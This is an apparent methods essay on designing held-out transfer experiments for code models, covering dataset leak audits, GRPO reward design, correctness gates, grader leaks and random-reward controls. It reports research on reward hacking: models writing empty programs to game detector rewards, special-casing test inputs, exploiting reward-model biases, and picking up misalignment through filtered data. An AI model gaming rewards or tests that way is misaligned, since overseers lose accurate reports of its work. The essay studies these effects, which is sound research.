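The team should check the dataset before training starts, using measures and limits that it wrote down in advance.

1. **Search for terms.** For each held-out quality, the team lists words that name it, such as "readable", "refactor", "fast", "edge case" and "test coverage", and adds general praise such as "best practice". It searches the requests, system prompts, teacher instructions, comments and explanations. A word search misses paraphrases, so a language model should read the same material afterwards.

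2. **Score both sides of each pair.** The team runs every held-out measure on the secure and insecure versions and calculates the average difference, separately for each vulnerability class. The fix itself explains some of this difference, and the previous section's overlap estimate says how much to expect. Anything beyond that is a possible leak. For the full loss, the team also compares the secure programs with the base model's own answers to the same requests.

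3. **Train a classifier on held-out features.** The classifier sees only features such as name length, comment density, nesting and the number of loops, and tries to tell security examples from control examples. The team tests it on programs it has not seen. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random security example a higher score than a random control example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This can reveal combinations of small differences that separate averages miss. The features should not include anything the fix has to change, or the classifier will simply detect the fix.

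4. **Look for near-duplicates.** *Secure-Instruct* compared its training programs with its security benchmarks and removed those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. This is the number of text fragments two programs share, divided by the number of different fragments in both together. A held-out experiment should make the same comparison with its maintainability, efficiency and test-writing tasks. Two date parsers with different variable names may share few fragments, so the team should also compare what the tasks ask for.

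5. **Ask people to compare.** Reviewers see both versions of a pair in random order, with the security fix hidden where possible, and choose the one that they would rather maintain. If neither side is better written, they should choose the secure one about half the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

### One pair through the audit

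Here is an invented pair that a team might have collected. The insecure version comes first.

```python
def get(n):
    q = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + n + "'"
    r = db.execute(q).fetchall()
    return sum(x[0] for x in r)
```

```python
def order_total(customer):
    """Add up a customer's orders. Split up for readability."""
    query = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
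    rows = db.execute(query, (customer,)).fetchall()
    return sum(row[0] for row in rows)
```

The term search finds "readability" in the description under the function's name. The scores are less clear-cut. Both versions have the same number of branches, so a complexity measure would show no leak. Both send a single query, so their speed doesn't differ meaningfully, and neither comes with tests. But the average length of the five names rises from 1.4 characters to 6.2, and only the secure version has a description.

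The two versions differ by eleven edits, but only the placeholder in the query and the separate parameter fix the vulnerability. The other nine edits improve the names or add the description. A mask based on text differences would include all eleven, so masking here would concentrate the training mostly on the nine edits that leak other qualities.

The team can repair the pair by starting again from the insecure version and making the smallest possible fix:

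```python
def get(n):
    q = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
    r = db.execute(q, (n,)).fetchall()
    return sum(x[0] for x in r)
```

Now only the two security edits remain, which is suitable for masked or preference training. But training on this program with the full loss would also teach the model to use names such as `q` and `r`. The remedy is to apply small fixes to programs that the base model wrote. Their names and structure already match the model's habits, so training on them should change those habits less.

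The last three checks are more useful for the whole dataset than for one pair. If, to use invented numbers, the classifier's AUC falls from 0.71 on the original pairs to 0.54 after the team has redone every fix this way, most of the difference it could detect is gone. The near-duplicate search may still flag this program as a near-duplicate of the SQL injection test set in a hotel booking system. That matters for measuring security but not the maintainability of date parsers.

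### The problem with selecting by score

The team can safely use held-out scores to report a leak but not to select examples, because selection changes the training.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of programs, the secure version is more maintainable than the insecure one in 300, equally maintainable in 500 and less maintainable in 200 (invented numbers). If the team removes only the 300 pairs in which both qualities improve, the remaining secure programs are on average less maintainable than the insecure ones. If it keeps only the 500 equal pairs, security improves in every pair while maintainability stays the same. This could teach the model to treat maintainability as irrelevant to security, even if the two often improve together in real code. A finding of no transfer would then apply only to data that the team had selected to show no connection.

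The selection also changes what the model learns about security. Parameterized queries and path checks alter maintainability scores, so the selection would remove them more often than it would remove a longer encryption key. The same problem arises if a team starts from a dataset already cleaned of code smells.

Changing how the team makes the data is better than removing individual pairs. If the audit finds better names on the secure side, the team can redo every fix as the smallest possible edit and run the audit again. The held-out score still influences the procedure, but it doesn't decide which programs stay. The team should report how many rounds it needed. It can also train one model on the original data and another on a version balanced by score, then compare the two. A smaller gain in maintainability from the balanced data would suggest that the visible differences between the pairs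 contributed to the result, though the team would have to keep the mix of vulnerability classes the same in both datasets.

### Held-out categories of harm

The most similar published experiment is on safety training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a Mistral-7B model that answered more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained versions of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category of harm. A larger model had written the safety examples by criticizing and revising harmful answers according to a "constitution", a list of principles. The four constitutions were based on virtue ethics, deontology (duty-based ethics), consequentialism and subordination to humans.

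The researchers trained some models on harassment and tested them on chemical and biological harm, and trained others on illegal acts and tested them on misinformation. To keep the test category out of the training data, they had Claude and Gemini screen 700 candidate requests for each training category. They removed two harassment requests that involved chemical or biological content, and found no misinformation among the requests about illegal acts.

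The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in each held-out category. "Broad" means the 500 safety examples covered all the main categories, including the one being tested.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, after harassment training | Chemical and biological, after broad training | Misinformation, after illegal-acts training | Misinformation, after broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
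| None (starting model) | 97.6 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 44.3 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Deontology | 36.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Consequentialism | 31.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
| Subordination | 44.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

The broad models correspond to the all-dimensions arm. Training on harassment achieved 60% to 78% of the broad models' reduction in chemical and biological harm, and training on illegal acts achieved 78% to 93% of their reduction in misinformation.

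The drop of more than 50 points is far too large to be noise, and the 95% confidence intervals of the narrowly trained models did not overlap with those of the starting model. The tests overstate the significance of the results because they treat five answers to the same request as independent. The chemical and biological category has only 42 requests, so a rate of 44.3% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a drop this large, but it makes the ranking of the four constitutions on this test unreliable.

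It is less clear what transferred. The screening covered the requests but not the answers. One answer about a coworker's reputation, written under the deontological constitution, cites "categorical moral prohibitions" against using others merely as means. Training on hundreds of such answers exposes a model to general rules against harm, which cover chemical weapons without naming them. The equivalent in a code dataset would be secure examples full of remarks about good engineering.

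The experiment also had no arm trained only on helpful examples. Drift alone seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, but comparing the trained model with the starting model cannot show whether it learned concern about harm or a general habit of refusing. A model that learns to refuse anything suspicious will do well in every category of harm. No single behaviour would improve names, speed and tests in the same way, so these results are only weak evidence that training on one code quality would improve others.

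The screening has to cover each held-out category, as a comparison outside the planned pairs shows. The models trained on illegal acts gave harmful answers to only 4.8% to 14.3% of the chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broad models. But the researchers had screened the illegal-acts training requests only for misinformation. One chemical and biological test request asks where to buy party drugs, which could equally count as an illegal act. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from overlap between the training and test categories.

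### Never shown and never named

Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), used a weaker form of holding out, in which the training data described the held-out behaviors but never demonstrated them. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about invented biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it on demonstrations of exploiting most of these biases. The model also exploited the biases that the demonstrations left out.

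This is evidence that a model can extend a demonstrated pattern to cases it knows only from descriptions, but not that it would do so without the descriptions. In a code experiment, a single explanation that good engineers "also avoid repeated queries" would move efficiency from "never named" to "never shown". The stricter "never named" standard can apply only to the new training, since any code model's original training data already covers efficiency and readability.

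### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a dataset that passes every check can transmit a teacher model's traits to a student. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data* (*Nature*, 2026). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for an animal or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it write number sequences, code or reasoning. They then filtered out references to the trait and trained a student on the remaining data, and the student acquired the trait.

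Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with number sequences. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it write 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They removed the badly formatted ones and trained a student from the same base model on 10,000 of the rest. They trained a control student on sequences that the same model wrote without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student usually named the teacher's animal more often than the control did.

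The size of the effect varied widely. With Qwen2.5-7B and politicians instead of animals, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B, almost absent in Ministral-8B, and weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. When the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student was less likely than the control student to name that animal.

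The most worrying result for an audit is that a classifier trained by Van der Weijden and colleagues could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, just above chance, but a low AUC on visible features does not rule out a hidden signal. The classifier was a simple logistic regression, so a stronger method might do better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes several, including probes that use a model's average internal representation of a dataset.

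A hidden signal is most likely to matter if the teacher and student share a base model. Using a teacher from another model family gives good but incomplete protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a wide range of subjects, and requests for code are far more varied than requests for numbers.

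Masking may help, depending on which tokens it removes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced subliminal learning to a few "divergence tokens", which teachers with different traits would predict differently. Masking those tokens mostly removed the effect. But a security mask keeps the tokens that differ between two programs, and some of these could be divergence tokens.

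A teacher model may pass on code-quality traits other than the one the team gave it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour also made the student more likely to choose related colours. Nobody knows whether security and maintainability are related in this way. If they are, a teacher prompted to prioritise security could also pass on some tendency to write maintainable code, through programs that look no more maintainable than the controls. Control data from the same teacher without the security prompt would not remove this effect, because the prompt causes it.

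This matters for the earlier suggestion to start from the base model's own programs. They are a good source of ordinary code, but if the base model also writes the fixes under a security prompt, the teacher and student are the same model. A person, a script or a model from another family should write the fixes instead. The team can also have the base model write a second set of fixes and train on each set separately. If maintainability improves only with the base model's fixes, and the audit finds no visible difference between the two sets, a hidden signal becomes a serious possibility.

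## Training by reward and keeping the grader blind

With reward training, the team has no example programs to check, but the grader can still reward a held-out quality. The grader's rules may cover more than security, or the programs it scores highly may also be the more maintainable ones.

### Group-relative policy optimization

Many projects now train code models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) describes them as follows.

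1. The model writes a group of G programs for the same request.
2. The grader gives each program a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of programs with a positive advantage more likely and those of programs with a negative advantage less likely.

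If two of four programs are secure and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Two safeguards keep the updates small. The first stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it passes a lower or upper limit, which Robeyns and Aitchison set at 0.8 and 1.28 times the previous value. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference copy.

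Every token in a program gets the same advantage. When a secure program gets a positive advantage, its variable names and comments become more likely, along with the placeholder in its query. If names have nothing to do with security, the effects on names cancel out over many groups, but if secure programs tend to have better names, those effects add up.

In GRPO, subtracting the mean also cancels any part of the reward that all programs in a group share. If all four are secure, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that some of the studies below use, compares each reward with a prediction from a second trained model instead of a group mean.

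### Why the reward needs a correctness gate

The simplest security reward is 1 if the grader finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. In an early experiment reported in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with this reward learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Other quality scores can also be gamed this way. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on a maintainability index.

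Yao and colleagues then built REAL, which trains models with PPO on a weighted average of two rewards, one from a defect detector and one for the share of unit tests passed. They also trained models on each reward alone. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests ("correct") and the percentage in which the detector found no defects ("clean"). The detector checks for SQL injection on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, and for maintainability faults such as missing type annotations on APPS+, a set of programming problems.

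| Reward | APPS+, 0.5B model: correct | clean | APPS+, 7B model: correct | clean | SafeSQL, 7B model: correct | clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 64.7 | 88.2 |
| Tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 87.1 | 5.9 |
| Detector only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 63.5 | 100 |
| Both (REAL) | 30.6 | 95.6 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 85.9 | 100 |

When the detector was the only source of reward, nearly all of the 0.5B model's APPS+ programs were clean, but fewer than one in twenty worked. The 7B model lost only 2.5 points of correctness, so rewarding one quality doesn't always greatly reduce correctness, but a team can't know in advance whether it will.

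The tests-only row matters even more for a held-out experiment. On SafeSQL, rewarding correctness alone cut the share of secure programs from 88.2% (75 of the 85 test tasks) to 5.9% (5 tasks). Perhaps pasting values into the query was the easiest way to get the right rows. A team that compared REAL with the starting model would credit the security reward with a gain of 11.8 points, but the gain over the tests-only model is 94.1 points. On APPS+, the tests-only reward hardly changed the 7B model's share of clean programs. A correctness reward can therefore have a huge effect on one quality and almost none on another, so the team has to measure it for each.

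Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, also added two scores together:

R = 0.6 R_func + 0.4 R_sec

R_sec comes from Bandit, a static analyzer that looks for security problems in Python. R_func gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program runs, 0.6 if it prints something, and up to 1 as it passes more tests. The partial credit gives the model something to learn from when almost no program passes.

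But an empty program is valid Python and runs without errors, so it earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. A program that passes every test but gets the worst possible Bandit score earns only 0.60. The sum is therefore higher for writing nothing than for writing a working program with serious vulnerabilities.

SecureCodeRL's pilot evaluation, with 20 prompts per model, did not show whether this happens in practice. Bandit found no security issues in any program, including those from a baseline model that wrote valid Python only 45% of the time. A broken program can easily count as clean. If R_sec was also 1 throughout training, it added the same 0.4 to every reward, and the model could not have learned anything about security from it.

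A correctness gate multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

r = c × s

Here c is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and s is its security score. An empty program now earns nothing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards for training on programming tasks, recommends this kind of correctness filter for code generation. It points to Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the code has run successfully. Rewarding speed can also make programs less correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a simple reward for short running times raised scores on a combined test of speed and correctness by 15% but lowered correctness by 2–4%.

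### What the gate costs

A gated reward is often zero for every program in the group, and the model then learns nothing from that group. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Beyond Execution* with DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, which writes a program by filling in masked tokens over several passes. They sampled ten programs per request, and the reward for passing tests stayed near zero throughout training. Choosing requests that the base model solves about half the time can avoid this, but the model then learns less about harder tasks.

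The correctness gate can also reward efficiency, because most test suites fail programs that run too long. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* uses time limits as one of its ways to reward speed, so a team that holds out efficiency should test correctness on small inputs with generous limits. Limits close to the normal running time also make the reward noisy. In the same paper, the speed ranking of unchanged programs against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average when they were timed on the busy training machines.

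A program can also pass the tests without solving the task, by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. Such code is useless to maintain. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect this, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. If the model learns the trick during security training, its maintainability will fall for a reason unrelated to security. Fresh test inputs make the trick harder, and the correctness-only arm should use the same tests so that both arms have the same opportunity to cheat.

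Finally, the gate makes correctness part of the training, and its share can grow over time. In REAL, the detector's reward levelled off before the reward for passing tests. With a gated reward, once almost every program is secure, r is nearly the same as c, and the trained arm is effectively training on correctness alone. If maintainability starts to improve only then, security is an unlikely cause. The team should record when s levels off and measure the held-out qualities both then and at the end of training.

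### How a grader leaks a quality it never names

A general-purpose analyzer is the most obvious risk. Ouyang and colleagues used the score of Pylint, a Python analyzer, as a reward. Pylint checks for undefined names and unreachable code, but also for unused variables, poor style and excessive complexity, and combines the results into one score from 0 to 10. A team could describe this reward as training for "fewer defects" and then report better maintainability as a held-out result, even though maintainability was already part of the reward.

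Their results also show how easily bundling can look like transfer. On HumanEval, DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of problems after training on the Pylint score, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. The Pylint score partly measures correctness, because it penalizes undefined names, which crash programs, so this gap doesn't show that learning to write cleaner code made the model better at solving problems. Training with a reward that checked only whether the output contained any code brought the model to 65.2%, which accounts for 11.3 of the 13.2 points. On two other benchmarks, training on the Pylint score beat training on test results by less than one point.

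Robeyns and Aitchison deliberately rewarded several qualities at once. Their grader combines Pylint, Bandit, the type checker MyPy and other tools into one score for maintainability, security, performance and reliability. In 159 comparisons, raters who didn't know which model wrote each program preferred the one from the model trained with this score 78.6% of the time. That is a good result for a developer who wants better code, but it can't show transfer, because the reward covered every quality the raters were likely to notice. In the paper's short example, the better program has type annotations and no unused import, and the grader has rules for both.

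Switching to a security-only analyzer helps less than one might expect. Bandit's standard rules include a warning about `assert` statements, which Python skips in optimized mode. Python tests usually contain many of these statements. If the model writes tests along with its program and Bandit scores both, every extra check in a test can lower the reward. This trains the model to write tests with fewer checks, even though none of Bandit's rules is about tests.

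Another standard rule recognizes hard-coded passwords by the names of variables. Bandit warns about the first of these programs but not the second:

```python
password = "winter-2019"
db.connect(user, password)
```

```python
p = "winter-2019"
db.connect(user, p)
```

Both have the same vulnerability. Here the model can raise its security score by choosing a worse name, so the leak would reduce maintainability.

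A language model judge may leak in less predictable ways. Even if its instructions mention only security, it reads the whole program, and tidy code may look more careful to it. This risk is plausible but not established, though judges make enough mistakes for style to matter. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged programs from their source code and flagged about half of the secure ones as vulnerable. Random mistakes would only slow training, but if the judge flags untidy programs more often than tidy ones, its mistakes reward maintainability.

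Rewards also affect code length, which can change a held-out score by itself, as the maintainability index showed. A grader that counts problems favours short programs, while one that divides the count by the number of lines favours padding. Robeyns and Aitchison's grader counts problems, and the models trained with it wrote shorter code on average. Ouyang and colleagues found that some combined rewards made answers much longer without making them more accurate.

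GRPO can change the length of programs even with a perfect grader. In the version that Robeyns and Aitchison describe, the algorithm divides each program's contribution by its number of tokens. If one failed program has 100 tokens and another has 400, both with an advantage of −1, each token of the longer one is penalized only a quarter as much, so long failures are discouraged less than short ones. Kadam cites work that identified this bias but found no study of its effect on code quality.

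### The selection effect

Even a grader that responds to nothing but security can change maintainability, because it favours some of the model's programs over others. A simplified model of training shows by how much. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes program y for a given request, r(y) its reward and q(y) its held-out score. Suppose that training only reweights these programs:

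p_λ(y) = p(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(y) exp(λr(y))

λ is the strength of the training. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and as λ grows it concentrates on the programs with the highest reward. This formula is the exact optimum when training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, with λ equal to 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum.

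The expected held-out score is E_λ[q] = Σ p_λ(y) q(y). To see how it changes, take the derivative of log p_λ(y), which is r(y) − E_λ[r]. This is the GRPO advantage before the division by the standard deviation. It follows that

dE_λ[q]/dλ = Σ p_λ(y) (r(y) − E_λ[r]) q(y) = E_λ[rq] − E_λ[r] E_λ[q] = Cov_λ(r, q)

The held-out score rises if it correlates positively with the reward among the model's own programs, falls if it correlates negatively, and stays level if the two are uncorrelated.

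Here is an invented group of four programs that the base model is equally likely to write.

| Program | Security reward r | Maintainability q | Probability at λ = 0 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.366 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.366 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.134 |

The mean of r is 0.5, the mean of q is 0.6 and the mean of their product is 0.35, so the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05. At λ = 1, the mean of q rises from 0.600 to about 0.646. This is slightly less than the 0.650 expected from the initial slope, because the covariance shrinks as secure programs become more likely. The mean of q can't exceed 0.7, the average q of the two secure programs, however strong the training.

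For a pass-or-fail reward, the calculation becomes simpler. If training raises the share of rewarded programs by Δs, and q₁ and q₀ are the base model's average held-out scores for rewarded and unrewarded programs, then

change in q = Δs × (q₁ − q₀)

In the example, the share of secure programs rises from 50% to 73.1%, and multiplying that rise by the gap of 0.2 gives 0.046 again. The calculation has the same form as the estimate of mechanical overlap, but here the gap includes everything that tends to accompany security in the model's own code, as well as the effect of the fix.

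The team can estimate the gap by sampling programs from the base model before training. With a gated reward, some of the gap may come from correctness, because programs that fail their tests may also be messier. The team can remove that part by calculating the gap only among programs that pass.

After training, the team compares the prediction with the results on the training requests. If the share of secure programs reached 73.1% and maintainability rose to 0.646, selection explains the whole gain. If maintainability reached 0.70 with the same share of secure programs, it must also have risen among the secure programs, the insecure ones, or both.

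### Leak or transfer

It's debatable whether the selection effect counts as a leak. A reward that is correlated with maintainability carries information about it, so under a strict reading the experiment has to remove the correlation. But the correlation may come from the model. If its secure programs are already more maintainable than its insecure ones, even a perfect security grader will give maintainable code higher rewards on average. The security training then causes the improvement in maintainability, which fits the definition of transfer.

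If reward correlates with better names, the source of the correlation should determine whether the team treats it as a leak or as transfer. If the grader scores a program higher for better names when its security is unchanged, that is a leak, and the team should fix the grader. If the grader ignores names and the model simply writes better names in its secure programs, the gain in naming is transfer. The team should still report this gain separately because it is weak evidence of a general tendency to write good code. The model may only be producing some of the programs it could already write more often than before.

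Names may improve even on tasks without security content because of a correlation in the training groups. Every date parser is equally secure, so the covariance is zero and reweighting predicts no change on that task. But a real model uses the same weights for every request. If well-named programs keep receiving higher rewards on database tasks, the model may start to use better names everywhere, including in date parsers.

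An extra arm can test for this. Before calculating advantages, the team sorts the programs for each request into groups of similar maintainability and compares programs only within a group. Training then rewards secure programs without also rewarding better names. If date parsers still improve, selection for maintainability is not the main cause. This arm uses a held-out score during training, so it can't replace the main experiment, and it has the same weakness as selecting training pairs by score.

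### Narrowing and testing the grader

**Single-rule graders.** The team can switch off all of an analyzer's rules except the one for SQL injection, so that style has little effect on the reward. This also narrows the training. A model rewarded only for avoiding SQL injection is less likely to learn to write secure code in general, let alone good code, so a finding of no transfer would be weak evidence about broader training. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the security rules that pass the planted-edit test described below.

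A narrow grader is also easier to exploit. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* used REAL's detector as the security half of a GRPO reward. With a 3B model, the training reward kept rising, but the share of programs that were both working and secure on separate test tasks eventually fell, ending at 38.8%. The final share was 57.3% when the researchers combined the detector with FALCON, their own grader, which attacks the program and records what happens. An experiment that used the detector without FALCON might find no transfer simply because security itself had stopped improving, so the team running it would need to measure security with something other than the training grader.

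**Grading what the program does.** FALCON points to another remedy, which is to grade only a program's behaviour under attack, so that its names and comments can't affect the grade. A language model can also grade this way. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 24% of secure programs when it judged records of execution, half as many as when it judged source code. Efficiency can still affect the grade if the records include timing, and the grader misses any vulnerability that its attacks don't trigger. FALCON also warns that reusing the same attacks throughout training may teach the model to resist only those.

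Behavioural rewards may also train security less effectively. When Yao and colleagues used security tests as the reward instead of their detector, 47.0% of the 7B model's programs on a broad security benchmark were free of detected vulnerabilities, compared with 82.9% with the detector. The comparison favours the detector, though, because it also scored the final programs.

**Comparing programs of similar length.** To keep length out of the reward, the team can have the model write 16 programs per request, sort them into four groups by length, and subtract the group's mean reward, rather than the overall mean, from each program's reward. A short program then gains nothing from being short. But the smaller groups will more often contain only secure or only insecure programs, which provide no training signal, so the team needs more samples for the same amount of training. Matching by length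 also distorts the comparison when the security fix adds lines, because a program with a path check is compared with insecure programs that are long for other reasons, such as extra features or comments.

**Planted edits.** Before training, the team can test the grader on programs in which it has changed a single held-out quality. It takes a few hundred of the base model's programs and makes several versions of each:

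- One version has meaningless variable names.
- One runs the same query inside a loop, which makes it slower.
- One comes with fewer tests.
- One has a real vulnerability, so that the team can check that the grader responds to security at all.

The security score should change only for the last version. The sample should cover every rule, because renaming has no effect in most programs but removes the warning in the one with the hard-coded password.

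The size of any leak can be put on the same scale as the selection effect. Suppose that edits which lower maintainability by 0.1 lower a judge's security score by 0.05 (invented numbers). The judge's sensitivity to maintainability, κ, is then 0.5. If the score is roughly true security plus κq, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r, q) = Cov(security, q) + κ Var(q)

In the group of four, the variance of q is 0.015, so the leak would add 0.0075 to the covariance of 0.05 that a perfect grader would produce. Most of the predicted gain would still come from selection. If the natural correlation were smaller, the same leak could account for nearly all of the gain.

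Planted edits only reveal leaks that somebody thought to look for. Each edit also has to change only the intended quality, which takes work. Splitting a function in two may slow it down slightly, and removing a comment may hide a reason the code is safe. After automated edits, the team should rerun the tests and have a person read a sample of the edited code.

During training, the team can score a small share of the model's programs for each held-out quality. It should calculate the covariance between those scores and the reward within each request's group, then average over groups. Pooling all programs would mix in differences between requests, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group mean. For example, an easy request may produce code that is both secure and tidy. Analyzer scores cost little to log, but maintainability ratings from a language model can become expensive. The covariance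 in any single group is also very noisy.

Nobody should use the log to steer the run. The held-out scores must stay out of both the reward and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. That choice can matter a lot, as in *RLPF*, where the reward peaked late in training and then fell. A team that picked the version with the best maintainability would be selecting for a held-out quality. It should choose by security and correctness instead, and ideally not open the log until it has chosen.

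If the covariance stays near zero while date parsers become more maintainable, selection is unlikely to be the cause. If it starts positive and falls to zero once nearly every program is secure, most of selection's effect should have occurred by then. A covariance that grows during training is more worrying, because later programs may exploit a weakness in the grader that early ones didn't expose. The team should then repeat the planted edits on programs from the later stages of training.

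## Control arms with random rewards

Reinforcement learning can change a model's code for reasons unrelated to security, even when the grader responds only to security. The random-reward arm measures these changes by using the same requests, settings and number of updates as the trained arm, but with rewards unrelated to the programs. If the model in the random-reward arm also starts writing date parsers that are easier to maintain, that improvement did not come from rewarding security.

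### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

In the simplest version, each program gets a reward of 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip. If four programs get 1, 0, 1 and 0, their GRPO advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite result, 0, 1, 0 and 1, is just as likely and reverses the sign of every advantage. Every result has an equally likely opposite, so each program's advantage averages zero.

Before clipping, the update for a request x points in the direction

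g = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which a change to the weights makes program yᵢ more likely. The coin doesn't depend on the programs, so the average over all tosses is

E[g | y₁, …, y_G] = (1/G) Σᵢ E[Aᵢ] ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) = 0

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same result by a different argument in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic graders. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of the bad answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of the good ones, its errors multiply the training signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. For a grader that flips a fair coin, both shares are 0.5, so J is 0. The survey cites experiments on code generation in which models learned nothing at J = 0.

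Even with an average of zero, a single run can change the model a lot. With groups of four, the tosses all match in only one group in eight, and the other seven each move the model in a random direction. After 500 updates, it may be far from where it started. The average over many runs can also shift, because opposite steps don't always cancel out. If a model already formats 95% of its answers correctly, a step can raise that rate by at most five points but can lower it by far more.

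### How clipping can favour likely outputs

Clipping could also turn random rewards into a consistent push. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it works as follows.

1. The model writes a batch of programs, and the algorithm records the probability of each token.
2. The algorithm updates the weights several times on this batch. Each time, it divides a token's new probability by the recorded one.
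3. For a program with a positive advantage, it stops encouraging a token once this ratio passes 1.2. For one with a negative advantage, it stops discouraging a token once the ratio falls below 0.8.
4. A token with a recorded probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never restrains its increases. But it does restrain decreases below 0.72. Random pushes up and down no longer cancel, and the token becomes more likely on average.
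5. A token with a probability of 0.05 can reach both limits, at 0.06 and 0.04. It gets no such advantage, and clipping stops encouraging it after a rise of only 0.01.

Random rewards could make a model's code more secure if it already writes parameterized queries nine times out of ten, or less secure if it usually builds queries by joining strings.

Clipping has no effect until the model has moved away from the version that generated the batch, so a team that makes only one update per batch will almost never trigger it.

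### Gains from random rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

The training amplified an existing habit. The model wrote Python-like code, without running any of it, in 65% of its solutions before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that this habit and accuracy rose together during training. The model could also improve without any training. In the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a "spurious" prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

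Random rewards often failed to help models in the Llama3 and OLMo2 families, and some Llama models got worse. The size of the Qwen gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the study in a critique of papers whose reported scores differ from those in official or standardized evaluations. If a model starts with an unsuitable prompt or answer format, part of its later gain may only make up for that disadvantage.

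The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for general readers recommends such rewards as a control in future work, along with tests on several model families.

### Three explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which would explain why the model's existing habit grew stronger. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by training the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

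They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the unclipped part cancels out over time, while a small correction that always points the same way could add up. But Mao and colleagues did 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four in which no token's ratio left the clipping limits, and five of those runs still gained more than ten points. Clipping may contribute to some gains, but gains can occur without it.

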